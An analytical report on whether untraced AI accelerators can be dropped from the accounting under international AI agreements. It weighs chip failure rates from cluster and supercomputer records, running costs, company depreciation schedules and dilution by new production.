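# How fast old AI chips lose strategic relevance, and whether untraced stock must be counted

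## Why untraced AI chips matter, and what could make them stop mattering

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200 and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Researchers have proposed several international agreements to limit the development of the most capable AI systems. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals, which rely largely on controlling AI chips. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are, but companies have already sold millions of them, and inspectors may never find some. How much the missing chips matter, and for how long, depends partly on how often chips fail, how soon they cost too much to run, and how quickly new production outgrows them.

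### What the chips do, and why agreements count them

An accelerator differs from the general-purpose processor (CPU) in an ordinary computer mainly by performing more calculations at once. A CPU can do the same work, but it typically takes much longer, according to TechTarget's *What is an AI accelerator*. AI developers use large fleets of accelerators to conduct research, train models and run them for customers, as described in *AI Chip Users* by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power exists and who holds it.

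Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). An H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s.

Training the largest models takes thousands of these chips working together. Each model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts over thousands or millions of small steps. Shavit (2023) explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that the weights of a large network do not fit in one device's memory. Developers therefore split them into shards and place one shard on each chip. All the chips contribute to every step, so they need fast links to one another. Gaming processors such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 have slower links, and Shavit's monitoring scheme does not cover them.

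The amount of computation a training run needs also matters. Shavit calculates that ten H100s could have trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in a year. A projected run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 4,000 H100s for a year, even if the chips ran at peak speed throughout.

This dependence on hardware gives inspectors something to count. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms. They are also expensive and specialised. But looking at a data centre reveals little about whether its training runs are allowed, because harmless and forbidden runs use the same machines. In the approach Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors locate the chips, check what each data centre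 declares about their use, and satisfy themselves that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

The bookkeeping works only for recorded chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats it as a separate task to verify that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. The untraced stock consists of chips whose owner or location the inspecting body does not know.

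### Why new chips are easier to track than existing ones

New accelerators come from very few places. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabrication plants for the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these bottlenecks could give every new chip an identity before any customer receives it.

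Shavit describes the chain of custody that would follow. Each silicon wafer would go from the plant to the firms that cut and package it, and the finished chips would then go to a buyer, whose name would be entered in a directory. If anything disappeared on the way, whoever held it last would be responsible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that would track each chip until it is destroyed, and compares it to the accounting of nuclear material.

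Chips already in the world offer no such starting point. Scher and Thiergart wrote that millions existed and that they knew of no central tracking. The public totals are reconstructions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* draws on company earnings commentary, analysts' estimates and press reports, and its *AI Chip Owners* then allocates the chips to companies. That allocation is imprecise for several reasons. A vendor such as Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers to a server assembler rather than to the eventual operator. A significant minority of computing power is listed under "Other" owners, and the figures for China leave out smuggled chips.

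Most of the world's stock nonetheless belongs to well-known companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a world total of 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI could link 15.7 million to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million went to China and the rest to smaller firms and unknown buyers. They expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That number is rough because it is the difference between two estimates. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. The sites that Epoch AI had identified housed only 15% of the chips, although it had looked only for large sites.

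To compare sites with different hardware, analysts convert each site's computing power into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same amount. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because the measure uses only peak speed, it is a poor guide to how well a chip performs on a given job.

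Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images reveal most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to hide them. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container. A large untraced stock could therefore escape satellite detection if it were split among small enough sites.

Untraced chips are less of a problem if an agreement brings all new chips under control. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors then need to hunt for hidden capacity only at the moment of entry. Apart from theft and smuggling, no chips are added to the untraced stock after that, and the chips already in it get older.

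### The argument from ageing

Shavit raised the thought that age might solve the problem. Governments might be unable to find or retrofit chips already sold, but the importance of those chips "may gradually decrease with Moore's Law", the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Shavit did not conclude that inspectors could ignore them. The same passage warns that unmonitored chips set a floor on the size of training run that the system can reliably detect. The stronger claim, that old chips can safely drop out of the count, needs an argument along these lines:

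1. **Failure.** Chips break down, and after some years few of an untraced stock still work.
2. **Cost.** The survivors use so much electricity and space for the work they do that their owners switch them off.
3. **Dilution.** New production raises the world total so fast that whatever still runs becomes a negligible share of it.
4. Therefore an untraced stock soon ceases to matter.
5. Therefore inspectors can confine their accounting to recent chips.

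The failure premise depends on the annual failure rate, the share of working chips that permanently stop working in a year. Interruptions that a restart or repair fixes do not count, so a cluster can stop every few hours and still lose very few chips.

Evidence for the cost premise comes partly from company accounts, which give each asset a useful life, the number of years over which the company spreads its cost. This is a bookkeeping figure, and a chip can keep working after its book value reaches zero. A cloud company retires a chip when a newer one would earn more from the same power supply, but a government with a secret programme may not care about earnings. Scher and Thiergart warn against confusing what companies do to save money with the limits of what a state could do, and they assume opponents are ready to spend billions of dollars on evasion.

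Dilution is the fall in a fixed stock's share of world computing power as new chips are added. It has been quick. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But a hidden cluster runs as fast after a factory in Taiwan ships another million chips as it did before. To conclude from dilution that the stock no longer matters, one must also assume that a stock matters in proportion to its share.

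Untraced chips are newest when an agreement begins, so they still matter for the first few years even if ageing eventually makes them irrelevant. Whether that exposure is tolerable depends on how quickly a violator could use the chips.

### Relative and absolute relevance

A stock of chips can matter in two ways. Its relative relevance is how much it can do compared with the computing power others hold at the time. Its absolute relevance is whether it can train or run a model of a given capability, whatever others hold.

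Let S be the combined speed, in FLOP/s, of the working chips that one actor can use together, and let W be the combined speed of everyone else's. Relative relevance is the ratio S/W. For training, the chips have absolute relevance if S × T is at least C, where T is how long the actor can keep them running and C is the number of FLOP needed to train a model to the given capability.

Chip failures reduce S and so weaken a stock on both measures. High running costs may shorten T if the owner is sensitive to cost. New production raises W but does not change S, T or C. Algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computing work needed to reach a given level of AI capability, lowers C and so makes an old stock more dangerous in absolute terms.

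Epoch AI estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of around 20 million. If somebody hid 10,000 H100s, they would have 0.05% of that total. If the world total then grew tenfold and the hidden chips all kept working, their share would drop to 0.005%. But at 10^15 FLOP/s each, they could still perform 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, or in a little over two days at half that speed. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would cap any training run at 10^24 FLOP.

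The same 28 hours may also produce more capable models as time passes. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. A model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 would then have required only about 1,000 two years later. At close to that rate, the hidden stock in the example grows in absolute relevance even as it loses nine-tenths of its relative relevance.

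How far scattered chips count towards S is disputed. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train a large model across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 data centres of 5,000 chips each doing the work of one large one, and judge that a state intent on violation would gladly pay 30% extra for this arrangement. Even so, a million untraced chips spread among thousands of unconnected owners are a much smaller problem than a million under one government.

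### Which agreements depend on which measure

The word "frontier" can obscure this distinction because, as Scher and Thiergart observe, it sometimes refers to the most capable models at a given time and sometimes to any model above a fixed level of capability. They expect verification to be much easier if only the most capable systems are a concern.

Some agreements aim to keep the compliant parties ahead of any violator. Aarne and Petrie argue for this approach in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Better algorithms let a small actor train a given model with fewer chips, but they usually help the owners of large fleets too, so those owners stay ahead and can use their stronger systems to defend against what the small actor builds. Aarne and Petrie conclude that governing "the ever-moving frontier" will probably be enough, without maintaining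 a fixed limit on capability indefinitely. If they are right, relative relevance is the correct measure, and dilution does improve safety. Their argument requires that the compliant parties keep advancing and that their defences work, but some dangers may favour the attacker however well equipped the defender is.

Other agreements aim to prevent anyone from building a given capability at all. The draft by Scher and colleagues is of this type, since it would halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. A violator only has to build the capability once to defeat such an agreement, even if it has no lead over anyone else, so absolute relevance is what matters. Dilution offers little reassurance here, because although the compliant parties may own a thousand times more chips, they have agreed not to train stronger models with them.

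Such a halt would also change how fast chips lose importance. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include caps on chip production, which would slow dilution. Restrictions on research into algorithms, which Scher and colleagues also propose, would help inspectors by slowing the fall in C. Growth rates measured in an unrestricted market may therefore be a poor guide to what happens after an agreement takes effect.

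### Three forms of cut-off rule

A cut-off rule exempts chips from accounting once they are older than a set age or perform below a set level. It can take three forms, which behave quite differently over time.

A **fixed production date** exempts every chip made before a named day. Chips made later can't join the exempt group, which shrinks as chips fail. The risk is that the date is set too late and exempts a generation of chips that stays useful longer than the negotiators expected.

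A **rolling age window** exempts each chip when it reaches a certain age, say five years. Another year's production becomes exempt every year, and while output is growing, each addition is larger than the last. The window also gives parties a reason to store chips until they qualify.

A **performance threshold** exempts any chip below a set speed, regardless of age. American export controls already define advanced chips partly by total performance and performance density, and Scher and Thiergart borrow that definition. Old chips tend to be slower, so the threshold exempts many of the same chips as an age rule would. But it doesn't limit how many exempt chips someone can own, and enough weak chips form a powerful cluster if their owner can link them.

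If a rule exempts only chips made before January 2023, a chip made in June 2024 must be counted for as long as it exists. If the rule exempts chips more than five years old, the same chip stops being counted in June 2029. If the rule exempts chips below a performance threshold, the manufacture date doesn't matter, and a slower chip made last month may already be exempt.

Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement could require registration even of fairly weak data-centre chips, because a registry costs little to run and would make it easier to extend oversight later if old chips proved more dangerous than expected. Exempting chips that owners are willing to declare would therefore save little. Searching for undeclared chips is the expensive part, so the case for a cut-off depends mainly on how soon inspectors can safely stop searching.

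## Failure records from AI clusters and supercomputers

Breakdowns would eliminate an untraced stock within a few years only if a large share of its chips failed permanently each year. Operators rarely publish how many chips fail permanently. They more often publish how many times a training job stopped, and the best-known failure rate for AI chips comes from such a count.

### The Llama 3 run and the 9% figure

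Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3 language models on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of the run, during which the job stopped 466 times. Of these stops, 47 were for planned work such as firmware upgrades and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed 148 of the unexpected ones to faulty GPUs (graphics processing units, the family of processors that includes Nvidia's accelerators) and another 72 to the high-bandwidth memory packaged with them. Treating each of these 220 interruptions as one lost chip, and scaling up to a full year, gives:

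220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9.1% a year

Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, published this figure and added that about 27% of the chips would fail over three years. (With compounding, it is 25%.)

The inputs to this rate are slightly uncertain. The Llama 3 paper lists the 148 interruptions as 30.1% of the total, but 30.1% of 419 is 126. The individual counts add up to 419 only if 148 is correct, so the percentage is probably the misprint. If 126 were correct, the rate would be 8.2%. The 220 also omits 48 interruptions from four smaller categories of GPU fault, and including them raises the rate to 11%.

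A bigger problem is the assumption that Meta lost a chip at every interruption, because faults that clear on restart also stop the job. Automated systems handled almost all the interruptions, and staff had to do significant work by hand only three times. Meta may well have lost more than three chips, since an automated system can swap a broken server for a spare, but the paper doesn't report how many chips failed permanently.

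A later Meta job had a lower fault rate than Llama 3's training run. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring run on about 32,000 GPUs that averaged 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Memory faults caused 155 of its 678 interruptions, and faulty GPU compute caused 50. If each server held eight GPUs, the calculation used for Llama 3 gives a rate of about 3.2% a year.

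Nearly all of the improvement came from interruptions due to faulty GPUs, which fell from about 6.1% a year to 0.8%. Those due to memory fell only from 3.0% to 2.4%. Salpekar and colleagues credit their earlier work on specific failure modes and the "aggressive isolation" of misbehaving GPUs. Isolation can mean permanently taking a bad chip out of service, so some of the gain may come from earlier removals. But better diagnosis would not reduce physical wear eightfold, so much of the original 9% was probably fixable.

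The 3.2% figure is also uncertain. The same paper estimates that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. If GPUs and their memory caused the same proportion of those failures, the annual rate would again be about 9%.

Another problem with interruption counts is that one bad machine can stop a job many times. In the 32,000-GPU run, engineers traced 37 interruptions involving numerical errors or silently corrupted data to seven servers.

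Some published rates are much higher. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. If that rate applied to individual chips, between 22% and 46% would fail within a year. If it applied to servers with eight GPUs each, at most 3–7.5% of GPUs would fail a year, since some of the faults would be in other parts. Vendor repair also returns hardware to service, but somebody hiding chips might have no vendor to send them to, and so could permanently lose chips that IBM could have had repaired.

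Even the removal of a server is weak evidence that any part of it has permanently failed. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU training cluster, reports that operators exclude servers for confirmed faults, for poor performance and sometimes purely as a precaution.

### Counts of chips that operators replaced

Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois, provides a direct count of replacements. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11.7 million GPU-hours of its logs, covering 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The study collected the error codes that Nvidia's driver records, and merged identical messages that appeared on the same chip within five seconds of each other to avoid counting one problem repeatedly.

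The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors and the H100s logged 1,821. The operators replaced four A100s and two H100s, which are annual replacement rates of about 0.4% and 0.8%. With so few replacements, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and 0.1% to 3% for the H100s.

Most of the logged errors came from the memory management unit, which can report a fault when a user's program is badly written. The raw ratio of errors to replacements therefore exaggerates how much a chip can survive. Uncorrectable memory errors make a fairer comparison. Delta's H100s had 24 of them, about one for every ten chips per year of running. That 10% annual rate is close to the widely quoted 9%, yet the operators replaced less than 1% of the chips a year.

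Most of these chips stayed in service because they can work around damaged memory. A100s and H100s can replace up to 512 faulty rows with spare ones, and each replacement takes effect when the chip next resets. If a replacement fails, the chip can still contain the error by ending the affected program and retiring the faulty memory page. Together these mechanisms handled 92% of the uncorrectable memory errors on Delta's H100s, leaving the chips usable. One memory error ended a user's job and kept the server out of service for about 19 hours before it accepted jobs again.

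The H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often per chip as the A100s. Most of the difference comes from their larger memory (96 gigabytes against 40), since the rate per gigabyte was only about a third higher. The H100s' other hardware was more reliable. The A100s had 3,857 errors in an on-board control processor and 1,922 on the links between GPUs, while the H100s, over a shorter period, had three control processor errors and no link errors. Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement to better drivers and to packaging that combines the H100 with a CPU in one module, so H100s sold separately may not be as reliable.

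*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also simulated a month-long job that needed all 608 H100s at once. To stay available 99.9% of the time, the job needed 31 spare GPUs (5%) if each failure took 2.2 hours to fix, but only 2% if recovery took five minutes. These spares mostly fill in for chips that are restarting, so the 5% is a poor guide to how many chips fail permanently.

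Delta's chips ran in fairly mild conditions. Liquid cooling kept them at about 40°C on average, and they were busy only 51% of the time (A100s) or 41% (H100s). The count also starts after a testing period in which the operators replaced defective hardware. A commercial training cluster may well lose more chips than Delta did.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis et al., 2025) used a much larger sample. It covered two of Meta's A100 clusters for 11 months and more than 150 million GPU-hours, equivalent to about 17,000 chips running for a year. Kokolis and colleagues examined the reliability of whole clusters and the jobs on them. They classified the failures, used past data to estimate how long a job would run before a failure, and proposed finding and repairing vulnerable servers. That remedy makes sense if faults are concentrated in a minority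 of machines. If they are, an average failure rate makes the typical chip look less durable than it is.

The longest record comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years from its six-year productive period. They used survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that can include chips still working when observation ends by counting them as having lasted at least that long. The data set that Ostrouchov and colleagues released has one record per GPU. A GPU is recorded as dead if the computer lost contact with it or if its memory suffered a double-bit error, which the chip can detect but not correct.

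Oak Ridge had to rework the GPUs in its Titan supercomputer three times, twice because of their mechanical assembly and once because of their circuit boards. According to a reader's notes on *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, GPUs were swapped because of a failing resistor. A bad resistor can disable a whole board while the processor on it still works.

A Titan GPU's lifespan depended heavily on its position in the machine. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the survival figures off the paper's graph for the lowest of three stacked cages, nearest the incoming cold air. Over 95% of the GPUs in that cage survived three years. Over 90% survived six years in the coolest positions and over 60% in the warmest, which at a constant rate means annual losses of at most 1.7% and 8%. GPUs in the top cage did worse, so Goedecke's survival figures are higher than those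 for the whole machine.

The only failure record for second-hand chips is small. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) bought 128 used V100s, a model Nvidia introduced in 2017, and ran language models on them for a year. They recorded 58 incidents, of which eight were true hardware failures. Only one of the eight was a GPU failure, a loss rate of 0.8% a year. They had stress-tested the chips first and discarded the unsuitable ones, so this rate covers only chips that passed. A violator assembling a cluster from used parts could run the same test.

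| Record | Event counted | Rate per chip per year |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, H100 | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 9.1% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000-GPU job | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 3.2% |
| Cui and colleagues, H100 | Uncorrectable memory errors | 10% |
| Cui and colleagues, H100 | Replacements | 0.8% |
| Cui and colleagues, A100 | Replacements | 0.4% |
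| Cao and colleagues, used V100 | GPU hardware failures | 0.8% |
| Goedecke on Titan, coolest positions | Deaths over six years | up to 1.7% |
| Goedecke on Titan, warmest positions in the lowest cage | Deaths over six years | up to 8% |

The evidence suggests that perhaps 1–3% of well-cooled chips are permanently lost each year in their first few years. A rate of 9% is pessimistic but possible where cooling is poor.

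None of these records covers Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100 and includes the B200. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, a March 2026 talk by Hoffman and Smith (2026), drew on two years of running large fleets at Nvidia. They write in the abstract that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees a failure every day. A daily rate of 0.01% would be roughly 3.6% a year, but they use the figure to illustrate scale, and "failure" may include faults that a restart fixes. The move from the A100 to the H100 suggests that chips with more memory will have more memory errors. Whether more of them will fail permanently depends on whether designers add enough spare memory. The H100 has more than twice the memory of the A100 but the same 512 spare rows.

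### The claim that chips last one to three years

A much shorter lifetime estimate has circulated widely. Shilov, writing for the technology site Tom's Hardware, reported that a data-centre GPU busy 60–70% of the time will typically survive one or two years, and three at most. His source was a social media post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor, quoting an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Shilov could not verify the architect's identity, but he found the claim plausible because modern chips give off 700 watts or more, which puts considerable stress on a small piece of silicon.

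Goedecke went back to the post, in which the architect says of chips under constant heavy use, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most." The post includes no failure count to support this opinion. The same account had posted similar screenshots that cited Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions, so Goedecke suspects the quote came from an interview Tegus arranged. He thinks such interviews reward people for sounding certain. But he is guessing at the architect's motives, and a Google architect could have seen real failure data.

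The claim fits the measured records poorly. If half of all chips failed permanently within two years, a fairly mild reading of the claim, Delta would have lost more than 220 of its 448 A100s in 895 days, but its operators replaced four. At a steady failure rate, the Llama 3 cluster would have lost about 820 chips in 54 days. Meta recorded 268 interruptions from GPU faults of every kind, and many of those faults were probably fixable.

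Delta's chips may have worked less hard than the architect had in mind, and 54 days may be too short to reveal wear. But Titan's GPUs lasted far longer than three years in a machine with known defects. Goedecke also cites Google's statement that eight-year-old TPUs were still running at full utilisation, and a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired an A100 server. Neither company said how many chips had failed along the way. The architect may have been thinking of how long a chip is worth running, which depends on cost.

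### From annual rates to surviving chips

If a constant share r of working chips fails each year, the proportion still working after t years is (1 − r)^t. The table applies this to four rates. The 1% row is roughly what the replacement counts suggest, and the 20% row is well above any rate in the longer records.

| Annual failure rate | After 3 years | After 6 years | After 10 years | Time until half have failed |
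|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 94% | 90% | 69 years |
| 3% | 91% | 83% | 74% | 23 years |
| 9% | 75% | 57% | 39% | 7 years |
| 20% | 51% | 26% | 11% | 3 years |

If 9% of chips fail each year, an untraced stock of a million would still contain about 570,000 working chips after six years and would take 49 years to shrink to 10,000. At 20% a year, about 260,000 would still work after six years, and the stock would shrink to 10,000 in 21 years. Even 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day at peak speed, if someone can bring them together. Random failure at any of these rates is therefore too slow to let inspectors ignore a large stock after a few years.

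This arithmetic is weakest in its assumption of a constant failure rate. Engineers expect the failure rate of many products to follow a "bathtub curve". The rate starts high as parts with manufacturing defects fail, falls and stays low for most of the product's life, then climbs again as the remaining parts wear out. Cui and colleagues saw the first two stages on Delta. The system logged a critical error every 0.15 hours on average during testing and every 1.4 hours during normal operation, when the error rate showed no clear trend.

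The third stage could change the answer considerably. In an invented example, 3% of chips fail each year for five years, and the rate then doubles annually, to 6%, 12%, 24% and so on. After six years, 81% of the chips would still work, compared with 83% at a constant 3%, so a study that stopped then could barely distinguish the two cases. With the rising rate, only 28% would still work after nine years, and about 1% after ten.

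The failure premise is therefore most plausible if failures rise steeply as chips wear out, but evidence is thinnest for that part of the curve. Titan's record comes closest to showing such a rise. Many GPUs in its warmest positions failed within six years, but fewer than a tenth of those in the coolest positions did.

### Heat, load and storage

Ostrouchov and colleagues found that reliability on Titan depended on how well the GPUs shed heat, and varied with fine details of the cooling system and job scheduling. This weakens the case for relying on attrition, because the owner controls the temperature. A well-funded state programme can install good cooling, but someone hiding chips in a converted warehouse may have to run them hotter, particularly if visible cooling equipment would reveal the site.

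Load matters partly because it produces heat. The unnamed architect cited by Shilov said that using a GPU less would make it last longer. Commercial operators rarely want to do this because an idle chip earns nothing. A government that keeps a reserve for one prohibited training run has no such reason to keep its chips busy.

Light use can still do some harm. Cui and colleagues note that a computer often loses contact with a GPU because the connection is loose or because repeated heating and cooling has damaged the contacts. Running a cluster in short bursts causes more of these temperature swings than running it steadily. Some memory and link errors can also occur while a chip is idle.

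None of the fleets above included chips in long-term storage. Unpowered chips are not exposed to the heat and electrical current that cause most wear in silicon, but damp, corrosion and rough handling can still damage their boards and connectors. Of the 128 used V100s that Cao and colleagues bought on the resale market and put into service, 127 lasted the year. But the team had screened out weak chips beforehand and did not isolate the effect of time in storage.

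Until someone measures how often stored chips fail, inspectors would be safer assuming that most of them still work. This assumption matters most for a rolling age window, because a party that stores chips until they are old enough to qualify might lose very few to failure.

### Spare parts

An owner can compensate for failures by starting with more chips than the job needs. Cao and colleagues kept 10% extra. If spares fail at the same rate as the other chips, a 10% reserve keeps the cluster at full strength for about three years if 3% fail annually, and for one year if 9% do. Keeping 10,000 chips working for six years would require starting with about 12,000 at a 3% annual failure rate, 17,600 at 9% and 38,000 at 20%. Failures therefore make a hidden cluster more expensive and somewhat larger, which makes it easier to find. At 3% or 9%, however, the owner would need less than twice as many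 chips, which is unlikely to stop a state willing to spend billions of dollars.

Many cluster failures start outside the chip. In the 32,000-GPU run that Salpekar and colleagues describe, storage drives, network cables, software bugs and faulty connections between devices also caused interruptions. In the V100 cluster, seven of the eight hardware failures were in parts other than the chips. Many of these parts can be replaced with ordinary computer components, and Cao and colleagues bought their motherboards, processors and network cards second-hand. When a server fails, its owner can move the surviving GPUs to another one.

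A dead accelerator is hard to repair because its high-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the processor, so a technician can't simply plug in a new memory module. Oak Ridge's work on Titan shows that a well-equipped organisation can fix faults on the surrounding board. The number of failed H100s that a determined owner could repair is unknown, since a commercial operator with a warranty has little reason to try.

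Better software also makes unreliable chips more useful. In ordinary large-scale training, one failure halts every chip. Salpekar and colleagues divided the work among several groups of GPUs, each training on its own share of the data, so a failure stops only one group. In their evaluation with about 98,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. An ageing cluster that fails often would benefit from the same technique if its owner has enough chips to form several groups.

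### Working chips that leave the record

Most chips in these records were still working when their records ended. The Delta study ended after 895 days with nearly all of the original A100s in place. Goedecke points out that Oak Ridge shut Titan down because newer hardware was a better use of its money, although Titan could have kept running. Cao and colleagues estimate that chips usually stay in a commercial data centre for around three years, in line with warranty periods. Operators thus tend to dispose of chips before anyone can observe when they wear out. The steep rise in failures might come in the eighth year or the fifteenth, and these fleet records are too short to show which.

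Operators' decisions also make the count of failed chips less accurate. A company training a large model may discard a GPU that produces occasional errors, because one error can stop thousands of other GPUs. That GPU could still be good enough to run a small model. An operator close to shutting down a cluster may instead leave dead chips in place, so they are never counted as replacements.

Retired chips often go to the second-hand market, where inspectors could easily lose track of them. The 128 V100s in Cao and colleagues' cluster were all second-hand, and almost every one still worked a year later.

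## What company accounts, rental prices and retirement dates show

The cost premise in the argument from ageing depends on owners switching off chips that still work. Company accounts, rental prices and the dates on which cloud companies withdraw old machines provide some evidence of whether owners do this, but none measures what a chip can still do.

### The same chip written off over three years and over six

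A company that buys a chip does not charge the whole price against that year's profit. Under straight-line depreciation, it spreads the cost evenly over the chip's useful life:

annual depreciation = (purchase price − expected resale value) / useful life in years

Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives the price of an H100 as roughly $30,000. Suppose the chip has no resale value and earns $12,000 a year after running costs for six years.

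| | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Annual depreciation, years 1–3 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Annual profit, years 1–3 | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| Annual depreciation, years 4–6 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Annual profit, years 4–6 | $12,000 | $7,000 |
| Book value after year 3 | $0 | $15,000 |
| Total profit over six years | $42,000 | $42,000 |

The chip does the same work and earns the same money in both columns. The longer schedule only raises reported profit in the early years and lowers it in the later ones. If the company scraps the chip after three years, total profit is $6,000 on either schedule. On the six-year schedule, though, the company will already have reported $21,000 in profit and must then write off the remaining $15,000 at once. Critics of long schedules expect write-offs of this kind.

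A company can also change its estimate partway through. After two years on a three-year schedule, the chip has a book value of $10,000. If the company then decides the chip will last six years in all, it spreads that $10,000 over the four remaining years, and the annual charge drops from $10,000 to $2,500.

### How the estimates changed

In 2017 the large cloud companies depreciated their servers over three or four years. According to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), these schedules began to lengthen in January 2020, when Amazon moved from three years to four because its servers kept earning money for longer than expected. Google and Microsoft also lengthened their schedules, and by 2024 all three companies used six years. Oracle also moved from five years to six in 2024, according to DSHR's Blog (2025).

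These companies had mostly settled on a six-year estimate before they began buying AI chips on today's scale. As SiliconANGLE points out, they based that estimate on experience with general-purpose servers and then applied it to AI chips.

In 2025 two of the largest buyers changed their depreciation schedules. Meta lengthened its schedule from five years to five and a half, while Amazon shortened its schedule back to five years for some equipment. DSHR's Blog quotes Amazon as expecting the change to lower its 2025 operating profit by $700 million, or about 1%.

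The estimates also differ among "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. SiliconANGLE lists six years for CoreWeave, five for Lambda and four for Nebius. All three rent out Nvidia hardware, so their estimates differ more because of their business plans and caution than because of the chips.

The estimates seem to have held in 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders that the company's chips, servers and networking gear last five to six years, as Tully (2026) reports in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*. CoreWeave kept the six-year figure in its annual report for 2025, according to Longport's *A belated slap in the face is still a slap*.

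### The case for a shorter life

Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, called stretching depreciation schedules one of the most common frauds of the modern era. He estimated that large technology companies will understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025). Burry believes that GPUs have an economic life of only two to three years. The short-seller Jim Chanos made a similar complaint about Meta's profits, and analysts at Barclays estimated that higher depreciation would cut earnings per share at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta by 5–10%.

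Kshirsagar, a former antitrust litigator who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. His main concern is competition. He argues that long depreciation schedules make AI services look cheaper to provide than they are, so the largest cloud companies and their partners can charge low prices while customers are choosing a supplier. By the time the full cost appears in the accounts, those customers may find it hard to leave.

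He illustrates the size of the effect with Microsoft. If the company spends $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure and half of it goes on computing hardware, one year's purchases add about $13 billion to annual depreciation over three years, or about $6.5 billion over six. The gap would close if Microsoft kept buying $40 billion of hardware every year, because annual depreciation would reach $40 billion on either schedule, after three years on the short one and six on the long one. Long schedules therefore raise reported profits most when spending is rising quickly, as it has been.

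The physical part of Kshirsagar's claim about chip life relies on the unnamed Google architect whose opinion Shilov reported, and the failure records contradict it. The economic part does not depend on that opinion. Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell product, runs trained models four to five times as fast as an H100, so a company with H100s has to compete against much cheaper computing even if none of its chips break.

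Chips could lose value faster as new generations arrive more often. Rihard Jarc, an investment writer quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule*, argues that the H100 stayed valuable for three years partly because Nvidia then released a new generation only every 18 to 24 months. Nvidia now aims to release one every year, which would leave a three-year-old chip more generations behind than the H100 was at that age. Jarc would write chips off over one or two years.

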